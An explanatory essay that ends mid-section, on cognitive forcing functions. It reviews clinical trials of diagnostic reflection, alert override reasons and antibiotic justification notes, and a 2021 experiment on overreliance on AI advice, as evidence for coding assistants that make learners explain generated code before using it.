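# Cognitive forcing functions as a model for AI coding assistants that make learners explain code before using it

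## What is a cognitive forcing function, and what problem would it solve for learners who use AI to code?

A cognitive forcing function is a step imposed when someone is making a decision that interrupts quick, habitual judgement and prompts deliberate thought. One example is the checklist a surgical team reads before operating. The idea comes from medicine, where physicians proposed it to reduce diagnostic error, and researchers later tried it on people who take advice from AI systems. It may also be useful in AI coding assistants, since many of their users are still learning to program.

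A student on a programming course opens a half-finished file in which one function, get_user_data, is still empty. The student types "complete get_user_data" into the assistant's chat window, accepts the working code that appears a few seconds later, and goes on to the next exercise. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) lists this request among the prompts that programmers sent to an assistant while getting to know an unfamiliar library. The student has completed the exercise, but may not be able to write the function the next day or notice if the assistant had got it wrong.

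### Making people stop and think

A coding assistant used in this way is a form of decision support, meaning software that gives a person a recommendation or warning and leaves the decision to that person. Here, the decision is whether to press "accept". A common problem with decision support is overreliance, which is following the AI's advice when it is wrong. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested forcing functions on people choosing ingredients for a meal with an AI's help. The paper notes that showing the AI's reasons beside its recommendation has done little to reduce overreliance and may even increase it. It suggests this is because people rarely judge each recommendation on its merits and instead act on a general opinion of how competent the AI is. A student who has accepted thirty good functions in a row will have a high opinion of the assistant, and may accept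 the next function without checking it.

This diagnosis draws on an account of thinking as two kinds of process, one fast and habitual, the other slow and deliberate. The slow kind relies heavily on working memory, the limited store in which people hold whatever they are reasoning about. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, argue that fast processes supply a default answer, which stands unless deliberate reasoning intervenes. A forcing function is meant to trigger that reasoning. The account is a simplification, as its proponents say. Evans and Stanovich have dropped the popular labels "System 1" and "System 2" because they suggest exactly two systems in the brain, and they reject the belief that fast thinking is always to blame for bias and slow thinking always gets the answer right. Wim De Neys, in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*,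 also criticises the assumption that people can reach some answers only by deliberating. An experienced programmer, for example, can correctly see at a glance that a loop runs once too often. Because slow thinking isn't better in general, the case for a forcing step needs evidence that, for these people and this task, accepting answers out of habit does some damage that deliberation would prevent.

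In medicine, the term originally referred to strategies that clinicians apply to their own thinking, which are milder than a locked screen. Pat Croskerry's *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003) describes strategies of this kind that emergency physicians can learn. *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) places them within a wider family of forcing functions that vary in strictness. The strictest make an error impossible, as when hospitals remove concentrated potassium solutions from wards. Explicit if-then rules are less strict, and some forcing functions only encourage the desired response. According to the 2013 paper, the cognitive kind depends on clinicians consciously applying a rule to themselves, such as ruling out the worst case before settling on a likelier diagnosis.

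Buçinca and colleagues built the step into software instead of relying on clinicians to do it in their heads. An assistant that withheld code until the learner explained it would go further. It would be about as strict as removing potassium from a hospital ward, but it would require the learner to think, and software can make someone type an answer much more easily than it can make them think about it.

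### Wrong code, and right code that teaches nothing

A forcing step before the "accept" button might keep a student from accepting wrong code, or from accepting correct code without learning anything from it.

Accepting wrong code is overreliance in the strict sense, and it is the closer of the two problems to the one the clinical work addressed. A physician who stops to reconsider is trying to get this patient's diagnosis right, and any lasting improvement in the physician's skill is a bonus. Accepting correct code without learning from it isn't overreliance, because the advice was good and, for the purposes of the exercise, the student was right to take it. The harm appears later, when the student has to write similar code alone or judge whether an assistant's work is sound.

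Preventing one of these harms does not necessarily prevent the other. Making a student run three extra tests before accepting code might catch many bugs but teach very little about how the code works. A step that made the student study correct code closely might teach a lot without catching any errors. An experiment in which people reject more bad recommendations after a forcing step therefore doesn't show whether they learned anything. To find that out, researchers need an unassisted test, which is a later task done without AI. They also have to show people some wrong code if they want to know whether the step catches errors.

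The two harms also call for different remedies. Almost any interruption that gets students to check the code might be enough to stop them from accepting wrong code. The natural remedy for failing to learn is self-explanation, which means explaining material to oneself in one's own words in order to learn it. The harms are still connected, because a student who learns nothing from correct code will be poorly prepared to spot mistakes later.

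### Is the loss of learning real?

The best direct evidence from programming is a randomised trial that Shen and Tamkin published in January 2026, done under a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. They recruited 52 programmers who wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming, which lets a program keep several jobs going at once. All participants had written instructions and web search, and half also had an AI assistant in a chat window. They had up to 35 minutes to write two pieces of code, a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could see the participant's code, and could produce a complete, correct solution to both tasks if asked.

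All 52 then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on the concepts behind Trio, reading code and finding bugs. Anthropic's summary of the trial, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), reports that the group that had used AI averaged 50% and the group that had not averaged 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The gap is about three quarters of a standard deviation, with a p-value of 0.010, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

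The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.391). However, four people in the group without AI ran out of time on the second task, while nobody with AI did.

The gap was widest on the quiz's debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin suspect this is because participants without AI had to fix more errors themselves, which gave them practice at debugging. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median participant with AI, and many of the errors in the group without AI came from misunderstanding Trio.

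The assistant could supply correct solutions, so bad advice probably contributed little to the result. The trial is a nearly pure example of people using correct code and failing to learn from it.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
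| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People in both the top and bottom rows let the assistant write the code, but those in the bottom row then spent a few more minutes asking about it and scored more than twice as high. The trial can't establish that the questions caused the difference. Shen and Tamkin assigned people to have the assistant or not, but participants chose how to use it, and a programmer curious enough to ask follow-up questions might well have scored high anyway. The 86% is also the average of two people. Anthropic's summary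 says that this part of the analysis draws no causal link.

The recordings show that some participants pasted the assistant's code and others typed it out by hand. Those who typed it took about as long as people working without AI, but their quiz scores were not notably different from those of the participants who pasted. Although this comparison is also observational, it gives some reason to doubt that a forcing step can teach learners anything just by slowing them down.

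It's unclear how far these results carry over to students, because the participants weren't beginners. Anthropic calls them "mostly junior", but by the paper's count more than half had been coding for seven years or more. They were paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as they could. They took the quiz straight afterwards, so the trial didn't measure how much either group remembered a month later. People without AI did score higher on average at every level of experience, but only four participants had been coding for three years or less.

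Some of the AI users later described themselves as "lazy" and wished they had paid more attention to how Trio worked. In two early pilots, between a quarter and a third of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway. People usually start to consider forcing functions when good intentions and instructions offer little protection, as seems to be the case here.

AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it. Those who could use AI did better on tests without it, by 0.28 standard deviations immediately and 0.21 a week later. Pooling 14 other studies, Contractor and Reyes found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). How learners use AI seems to matter a good deal. Walker, Fesler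 and colleagues, whose review for Stanford's AI Hub for Education had reached 52 causal studies by November 2026, conclude that AI looks better for learning when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, though neither use helps consistently. In one of those studies, which is close to the get_user_data case, university beginners in Canada who had AI generate whole coding solutions did well on the task but showed limited understanding of the solution.

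Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers gave learners the same AI tool but randomised how they steered its use. In four, steering learners away from delegating work to the AI raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. The smallest gain came from requiring pupils to take notes, which is perhaps the closest of these interventions to a forcing function. In one of the other two experiments, written guidance got students to paste fewer questions into the AI, but their exam scores didn't rise.

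### The proposal

Under this proposal, the assistant writes and displays code as usual, but the learner can't insert it into a file or run it until they have explained, in their own words, what it does and how, well enough to pass a check. This kind of step is an explanation gate, and a few research teams have built and tested versions of it.

A gate that makes learners explain code before using it requires more than the successful participants in Shen and Tamkin's trial did. Those participants chose to ask the assistant for explanations and didn't have to explain anything themselves. A gate applies to everyone, including students who already understand the code and students who only want to get past the gate. It also differs from a commit-first design, in which users must give their own answer or next step before seeing the AI's, because the learner sees the finished code first and only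 has to explain it.

Requiring learners to explain code before using it could help them in two ways. They might reject or fix more of the assistant's wrong code, or they might do better on an unassisted test after working with correct code. For students on a programming course, the second benefit matters more.

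## What happened when clinicians were made to reflect or to give a reason?

An explanation gate would require a learner to think about a piece of code and then write something down. Medicine has tried both demands, but separately. Researchers who study diagnostic error have tried to make physicians think again before they settle on a diagnosis, while designers of hospital ordering software have required prescribers to give a reason before they dismiss a warning. Both methods add a step before a decision, but they target different mistakes, so success with one is little evidence about the other.

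### Thinking again before a diagnosis

Croskerry's 2003 proposal assumed that faulty thinking underlies most diagnostic errors in emergency departments, and that physicians can prevent many of them by monitoring their own reasoning. *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* divides the strategies into universal, generic and specific ones. A generic strategy covers a situation that often leads to error across much of medicine, while a specific one is for a particular clinical context in which a bias often appears, according to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*. A typical rule is to look for a second fracture after finding the first. Croskerry wanted both trainees and practising clinicians to learn such rules, to "inoculate" them against error.

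Others have turned the idea into procedures. In a diagnostic time-out, the physician pauses to go over the case again before acting on a diagnosis. *Toward Safer Diagnoses* describes the TWED checklist, which has the physician consider threats to the patient, what else the illness could be, whether there is enough evidence, and whether dispositional factors such as tiredness are distorting the judgement. Some procedures require the physician to rule out a particular alternative, while others, including an example in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, require naming other possible diagnoses before committing to a first impression.

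*Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) reports a controlled trial with 191 senior medical students at McMaster University in Canada. During a four-week emergency medicine rotation, 145 of the students attended a 90-minute seminar on two common errors: stopping the search after finding one problem, and choosing a common diagnosis because it comes to mind easily. They learned to watch for both errors, practised on cases and got feedback. The other 46 had that time for private study. More than three weeks later, all the students diagnosed six test cases included among the 48 questions of the end-of-rotation exam.

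The training made no detectable difference. On cases with two things wrong, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the controls looked for a second diagnosis. Where an uncommon diagnosis was correct, 45% of each group found it. On two cases with nothing further to find, 64% of the trained students and 77% of the controls reported a second diagnosis. Both groups were at least as ready to see a second problem when there was none as when there was one, which suggests that looking harder doesn't help much if students can't recognise what they are looking at.

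Sherbino and colleagues didn't randomise their trial. They gave the seminar to the first eight groups of students and used the next three as controls. With so few controls, they could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. The exam also didn't prompt students to use what they had learned in the seminar, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from a step that software imposes while someone is making a decision.

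Sherbino and colleagues suggest that the forcing strategies may have failed because novices lack the experience to make snap judgements. If novices are already reasoning slowly, there is no fast habit to interrupt, and asking for more caution might overload their working memory. Experts could therefore benefit most from forcing strategies, which would count against using them in a tool for learners. However, a medical student alone with an x-ray has to produce the diagnosis, whereas a programming student with an assistant has a finished answer on the screen. The programming student may therefore have a habit of accepting answers without thinking them through, which a forcing strategy could interrupt.

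Researchers have also tried prompting people while they work on a case, which is closer to what software would do. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) describes a randomised trial in which medical professionals from the UK, Ireland and North America solved online cases built to induce bias. Monash Health (2020), an Australian health service that reviewed this literature, reports that the tool had no measurable effect overall. The investigators also interviewed 20 doctors who thought aloud, and the strategy did seem to improve the subjective quality of their thinking. People can apparently feel that such a step helps without getting more answers right.

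*Cardiac examination and the effect of dual-processing instruction in a cardiopulmonary simulator* reports three randomised experiments with novice, intermediate and experienced trainees. Instructors told some trainees to use both fast and slow reasoning, and repeated this during teaching, practice and the test. The instruction didn't change the probability that trainees assigned to the correct diagnosis in any group, although it may have reduced the effect of bias on novices when the bias favoured a wrong answer.

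Reviews that pool many studies are more favourable. *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly, 2016) covered 28 studies. A summary of that review from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality identifies cognitive forcing and guided reflection, in which a clinician works through the alternatives with structured prompts, as the approaches that consistently helped, and recommends wider use of both. Lambe's group then tested guided reflection on medical students and found no effect on diagnostic accuracy (*Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*). *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and Gunput, 2022), a later meta-analysis of 26 studies, estimated a small improvement in accuracy.

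Some individual studies behind that average did find improvements. The emergency medicine review describes a mnemonic checklist that improved medical students' decisions in written cases, and a randomised trial in which mental health professionals taught about debiasing made fewer errors diagnosing bipolar disorder in children. These too were exercises on paper. As *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* points out, researchers have done most of this work in experiments and simulations, so there is little evidence about what happens on a busy ward.

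If reflection helps only people who already have the relevant knowledge, we would expect a small average gain with many null results. Norman (2016), who also worked on the McMaster trial, takes roughly this view in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, concluding that teaching people to recognise biases doesn't reduce errors, while helping them reorganise what they know brings small but consistent benefits. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, likewise gives gaps in knowledge about as much weight as bias. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, a randomised experiment, a list of possible diagnoses for the patient's symptom made advanced medical students more accurate, but only when it included the correct diagnosis. The list seems to have worked by supplying an answer they had missed, which a pause alone could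 not have done.

Telling a student to reflect on an asynchronous function may therefore achieve little if the student doesn't know what one is. Requiring an explanation before the student can use the code may work better, because a student who can't explain the code has a reason to find out how it works. The benefit would then come from finding out, and would depend on whether the tool makes that easy.

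### Warnings that ask for a reason

Hospitals and clinics have far more experience with written reasons. When a clinician orders a drug, the ordering software checks it against the patient's record and displays a warning if it detects a problem such as an allergy or a dangerous interaction with another drug. The clinician can cancel the order or override the warning. Many systems prompt clinicians who override a warning to pick a reason from a menu or type one.

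Clinicians override most of these warnings. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* counted 7,098 interaction warnings for inpatients at one hospital and found that physicians overrode about 92% of them. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, meaning that clinicians stop reading the warnings because there are so many and a large share are irrelevant.

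In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged 158 of 496 overrides of drug alerts in primary care, just under a third, to be inappropriate. They judged the rest to be appropriate, which means those alerts had interrupted clinicians unnecessarily. But the 158 included drug combinations that put patients at risk of seizures, heart damage or a sharp drop in blood pressure, and clinicians ordered them even though they had to give a reason.

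Clinicians gave little detail in their reasons. The most common in those 496 cases was "will monitor as recommended" (43.9%), a promise the software can't check when it is made. Clinicians chose "other" 98 times but typed an explanation in only 18 of those cases, and six of the explanations were essentially that another clinician had recommended the drug. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, also lists "will monitor" among the most frequent reasons, along with "will adjust the dose" and "patient tolerated before".

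The largest collection of override reasons comes from *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, which analysed more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Clinicians selected no reason in 37.7% of them. In another 43.3% they selected "physician approved override", which only records that the override took place. They typed their own text in fewer than one case in 200, and 68% of those entries were nonsense, such as a single letter or "CCCC". A student could also type nonsense to get past a box that asks for an explanation of code.

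Typed comments can be informative when a warning concerns a decision that clinicians want to dispute. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied a prompt about blood pressure treatment in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 59.6% of the time and left 98 free-text comments. Commonly, they wrote that the patient couldn't tolerate the drug, another doctor was responsible for the matter, the recommendation was wrong, or the prompt interrupted the visit. Comments like these would help somebody redesign the prompt, but they don't show that writing them changed any clinician's mind.

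Brian Strom's team at the University of Pennsylvania ran a randomised trial to test whether asking clinicians for a reason changes what they prescribe. Warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, can cause serious bleeding in patients who also take common anti-inflammatory painkillers. At two of the university's hospitals, one group of clinicians saw the ordinary warning about this combination, which they could dismiss. According to the university's registry entry, *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*, the other group saw a new warning that made them pause and enter a specific reason for overriding it, and the team expected this to reduce the number of dangerous orders.

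In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) randomised 1,963 clinicians and followed them for about 16 months. Clinicians who had to give a reason dropped the order after 25% of warnings, compared with 28% for those who saw a passive message. The adjusted odds ratio for an inappropriate order was 1.22 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16), so the trial can't exclude a modest effect in either direction. It is the most direct clinical test of whether requiring a reason is enough to change a decision, and it provides no evidence that it is.

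### Blocking the order

The same team tested a much stricter alert on another dangerous drug pair, warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. According to Penn Medicine, a soft stop only displays a warning, a hard stop blocks the order altogether, and a "nearly hard stop" blocks it unless the clinician certifies, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needs both drugs. Strom and colleagues compared a nearly hard stop with the hospitals' usual practice of having a pharmacist intervene.

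Nearly 2,000 clinicians took part, and their orders triggered 342 warnings. After 57.2% of the warnings in the nearly-hard-stop group, the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in the comparison group.

The university's review board, which oversees the ethics of research on people, ended the trial after six months because the software had delayed drugs that four patients in the nearly-hard-stop group needed. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None of the four came to harm. The board had at first refused to approve the trial because its members thought the block would so obviously work that it would be unethical to leave the comparison group without it.

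The block was effective at stopping orders but could not distinguish appropriate orders from inappropriate ones. About 300 patients a year at these hospitals receive both drugs, Strom noted, and some of them, such as certain patients with HIV, should. The trial's main measure of success was whether a clinician gave up on an order, so it counted wrongly abandoned orders as successes. Designers of a coding assistant that locks code until the learner passes a check could misjudge its success in the same way if they looked only at how often learners stopped using code.

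### A reason that other people can read

The strongest evidence for written reasons comes from a trial on antibiotic prescribing. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds, bronchitis and other respiratory infections that the drugs won't cure. Earlier campaigns had mostly tried to educate doctors, according to the trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*. The trial's designers instead assumed that most doctors already knew the guidelines and prescribed antibiotics anyway.

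In a trial published in 2016, Daniella Meeker and colleagues randomised 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to receive any combination of three interventions, or none, for 18 months. In one intervention, "accountable justification", the software prompted clinicians for a written justification when they ordered an antibiotic for an infection that didn't call for one. It displayed a warning that the text would appear in the patient's record as an antibiotic justification note. If they left the box empty, the record would read "no justification given", but no note was added if they cancelled the order.

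In practices with this prompt, the rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2%. It also fell in practices with no intervention, from 24.1% to 13.1%, perhaps because every clinician had taken a short course on the guidelines and knew that researchers were watching. The difference between the two declines, about 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1), is the fairer estimate of the prompt's effect. A smaller pilot of the same methods, which *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* also covers, found no significant effect, but its confidence interval was too wide to rule out a large one.

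Another intervention, "peer comparison", worked nearly as well without asking clinicians for a reason. Clinicians received emails comparing their rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the "top performers", and their rate fell by about 5 percentage points more than in the control practices. The remaining intervention, a screen that suggested alternatives to antibiotics, had no clear effect.

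The researchers then ended the interventions and measured prescribing again 12 months later. According to Medical Xpress (2017), inappropriate prescribing had risen from 6.1% to 10.2% in the justification group but only from 4.8% to 6.3% in the peer comparison group. It continued to fall in the control practices, from about 14% to 12%, so the justification group had lost most of its advantage over them within a year. Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017) reports the investigators' explanation that peer comparison may have made careful prescribing part of how clinicians saw themselves as professionals, whereas the justifications depended on a prompt that had been removed. Jeffrey Linder, who led the follow-up, suggested that clinics might keep the interventions permanently.

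A clinic can reasonably keep the prompt on for as long as its doctors prescribe antibiotics, because the prompt is cheap to run. That would be a poor solution for a programming course, where the gate is meant to leave students able to work without it. The follow-up is the closest this clinical work comes to an unassisted test, and the justification prompt had poor results on it. The comparison is only partial, since the doctors already knew the guidelines and the prompt wasn't meant to teach them anything.

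### What made the justification prompt effective

Meeker's prompt and Strom's reason box look similar on screen, but only one of them changed prescribing. The trials differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, though some explanations fit the evidence better than others.

Warnings probably need to be rare to work, because a clinician who meets dozens a day will treat a new one like the rest. *Improving acceptance of computerized prescribing alerts in ambulatory care* (2006) describes 31 Boston-area practices where only warnings of high or critical severity interrupted clinicians, who accepted 67% of them. But showing fewer warnings doesn't always raise acceptance much. When one health system stopped showing its interaction warnings of intermediate severity, acceptance of the remaining warnings rose by only 2 percentage points, to 7.4%. Strom's reason box failed even though its warning was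 rare. The 1,963 clinicians in that trial saw 1,024 of the painkiller warnings in 16 months, or about one for every two clinicians, though these arrived among many other warnings.

The antibiotic prompt also appeared where the clinician already knew a better option. Under the guidelines, clinicians should not prescribe antibiotics for a cold, and a patient who leaves without them is usually no worse off, so it was safe to drop the prescription when prompted. With warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the right decision depended on the patient, and dropping the order could leave someone untreated for days.

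Who would read the answer seems to have mattered most. An override reason goes into the ordering system, where the prescriber can reasonably expect nobody to look at it. A justification note goes into the patient's record, where colleagues and possibly the patient will see it, and a box left empty is visible there too. The success of peer comparison supports this interpretation, because it put clinicians' professional standing at stake without asking them to write anything. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a 2026 review of randomised trials in children, also supports it, since measures involving accountability and feedback reduced prescribing more consistently than digital tools alone.

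None of this requires the clinician to have reflected. Someone who cancelled the order because a colleague might read "patient insisted" would count as a success, and so would someone who cancelled just to avoid typing. Having to give a reason made ordering slightly more work, while cancelling, which was the right choice, needed no reason. A student facing an explanation gate has no alternative that is both easy and right. To avoid the box, the student would have to write the function unaided, which takes much longer than explaining it, or copy the code from an assistant that has no gate.

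## What did the main experiment on AI advice test, and did it ask anyone for a reason?

The clinicians in those trials were making their own decisions when software interrupted them, but people advised by an AI already have an answer in front of them. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing functions on people advised by an AI and found that the steps helped them catch wrong advice. Later papers on AI tools regularly cite the experiment as evidence that such steps work. None of the steps in the experiment asked anyone for a reason, though some later papers, including one about learning to code, describe the experiment as if they had.

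### The meal task

Buçinca and colleagues chose food as their subject because laypeople know something about it, and experts such as judges and clinicians are hard and expensive to recruit. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten. They also picked a replacement that was low in carbohydrates and similar in flavour from another list of about ten. Every meal contained one ingredient with far more carbohydrate than the others.

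The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its mistakes. It recognised the high-carbohydrate ingredient in 75% of the questions. In the other 25%, it missed that ingredient and recommended replacing the one with the next most carbohydrates, which was a low-carbohydrate food. The advice listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so participants could find the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph.

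Two designs showed the advice immediately, with an explanation that listed four possible replacements and estimates of how much carbohydrate each would cut and how similar it would taste. One of these designs also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure.

Three forcing designs gave people the same advice and explanation but added a step before showing them. With advice on request, people had to click a button to see the AI's recommendation. With own answer first, a commit-first design, they made both choices unaided, then saw the advice and could change their answer. In the third design, they waited 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. The researchers expected people to use that time to form their own view. For comparison, some participants did the task without AI.

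Each participant answered two blocks of 13 questions, with a different design in each block. The researchers discarded the first question of each block as practice, and the advice was wrong on three of the remaining 12. The session took about 15 minutes and paid $2.50, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each batch.

The researchers recruited 260 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and kept 199 in the analysis. They removed 12 who had seen only designs that the paper doesn't report, and 49 who had picked ingredients that weren't on the plate in more than 55% of the questions. Removing careless participants is reasonable in an experiment, but it means the study offers no evidence on how a forcing step affects inattentive students, whom a course also has to teach.

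### What the forcing steps changed

The paper's main comparison combines the three forcing designs into one group and the two explanation designs into another.

| | No AI | Explanations alone | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the high-carbohydrate ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's choice of ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
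| Got the whole answer right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Got the whole answer right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

On questions where the AI would have misled them, people working alone found the ingredient 49% of the time, while people who immediately saw the AI's advice and explanation found it only 8% of the time. With a forcing step, people found it 27% of the time, recovering a little under half of the drop. Overreliance on the choice of ingredient fell from 64% with explanations alone to 48% with forcing (p = 0.003). Other mistakes were about as common with explanations alone (27%) as with forcing (26%), so the forcing steps seem to have replaced wrong answers copied from the AI with right ones.

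The results for the whole answer look much worse, partly because the researchers counted an answer as correct only if it named both the right ingredient and the single best replacement. They had calculated the best replacement from carbohydrate content and a database of flavour molecules, and nobody could work it out from a photograph. Finding the ingredient is therefore the fairer test of whether people were thinking about the advice.

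When the AI was wrong, people who found the ingredient chose the best replacement roughly a third of the time, whether they had no AI, explanations alone or a forcing step. Forcing apparently helped people notice that the AI had missed something without making them better at the part of the task they knew little about. This fits the clinical results, in which reflection alone did little for people who lacked the relevant knowledge.

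### Why the overall score didn't improve

Buçinca and colleagues had predicted that forcing would also raise scores across all the questions, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong, but they found no statistically significant difference. People got the whole answer right 33% of the time with forcing and 35% with explanations alone. Both groups did about twice as well as people with no AI, but fell well short of the AI's own accuracy of 75%.

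The paper's comparison of designs doesn't give separate scores for the questions on which the advice was right, but the published figures imply them. A quarter of the advice was wrong, so:

overall score = 0.25 × score on wrong advice + 0.75 × score on right advice

The score on questions where the advice was right works out to about 46% for explanations alone, (35 − 0.25 × 3) / 0.75, and about 41% for the forcing designs, (33 − 0.25 × 9) / 0.75. Forcing raised the score by 6 points on the quarter of questions where the advice was wrong, which adds 1.5 points to the total. But it appears to have lowered the score by about 5 points on the other three-quarters, which subtracts about 3.5.

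The same calculation for finding the ingredient gives about 72% on right advice with explanations alone and 67% with forcing. The gain on wrong advice was much larger here, at 19 points, and slightly outweighed the loss on right advice.

These figures are approximate because the published percentages are rounded averages, adjusted for differences between participants, and don't combine exactly. Each overall score also has a standard error of about 2 points, so the apparent 5-point loss on right advice could easily be due to chance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) nevertheless states that the forcing functions reduced reliance on correct predictions as well as incorrect ones.

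A loss of this kind is plausible, because a step that makes people less inclined to follow the AI will sometimes put them off good advice. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found this effect when people had to request the advice. They asked 80 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. When people had to press a key to see the AI's verdict, they did so in only about 27% of cases. With this requirement, they did slightly worse on pairs the AI had judged correctly than when the verdict was always visible. They did somewhat, but not significantly, better on pairs the AI had judged wrongly, and their overall accuracy was about the same.

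So whether a forcing step improves overall scores depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the scores in the meal experiment held at other error rates, forcing would help people find the ingredient more often overall once the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. It would help them get the whole answer right more often once the AI was wrong more than about 44% of the time. The scores would probably shift somewhat, though. Kokje and colleagues cite earlier face-matching work in which people adjusted how much they relied on the AI according to its accuracy, even when nobody told them how accurate it was.

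A coding assistant that solves nearly every introductory exercise would be well below either threshold, so catching wrong code is a weak reason to put a forcing step before every exercise. The argument for the step would have to be that it helps people learn, which the meal experiment didn't measure.

### Nobody had to explain anything

In every version of the meal task, participants answered by choosing from two menus. In one version they also had to click to see the advice, and in another they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The most demanding version had them choose their own answer before seeing the advice, but they didn't have to give a reason for it. After seeing the advice, they could keep or change their answer without explaining why.

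The participants weren't clinicians, and their task was to swap ingredients rather than diagnose patients. Most had been to college or were still there, and their average age was 37. Buçinca and colleagues list the task's low stakes among the study's main limitations, but they expected the results to generalise because experts making serious decisions also rely on mental shortcuts.

Two later papers describe the experiment in ways that match none of its three designs. Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, write that the three forcing functions "require users to explain why they accept or reject AI recommendations". Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) attribute the reduction in overreliance to having users "explicitly consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong".

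The 2021 paper may have contributed to the confusion. When it introduces cognitive forcing, it lists examples from other fields, such as asking a person to explicitly rule out an alternative, and a hurried reader could think the researchers tested that. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) avoids this mistake. It places cognitive forcing among the methods that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves, which fairly summarizes what the designs were meant to do.

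The error matters because Kazemitabaar and colleagues were designing tools for people learning to program, and one of their techniques makes learners answer questions about generated code before they can use it. Anyone who trusted their account of the 2021 experiment would think that requiring explanations had already reduced overreliance in a controlled test. Their own experiments don't depend on that account.

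The 2021 experiment supports making people wait for advice, ask for it or commit to an answer before seeing it, but it doesn't show which of these works best. The three designs didn't differ significantly, but with 199 people spread over so many conditions, the experiment could have missed a real difference. Kokje and colleagues point out that because the paper reports the three together, it is hard to tell whether advice on request reduced overreliance by itself.

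The experiment provides no direct evidence about explanation gates. All three forcing steps came before the advice, when people could still form a view uninfluenced by it. With an explanation gate, the learner has already seen the answer, so any benefit has to come from studying it.

Krzysztof Gajos, one of the 2021 researchers, and others later ran three experiments on nutrition decisions. According to Kazemitabaar and colleagues, people learned more when the AI gave them an explanation without a recommendation and left them to work out the answer. A coding assistant based on that finding would explain the relevant concept and leave the learner to write the function.

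### Answering before seeing the advice

Yan (2026) tested a commit-first design on its own in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. The 240 participants were trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a rationale for it, each from four options. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice was to call on students at random, on the grounds that the student wasn't engaged.

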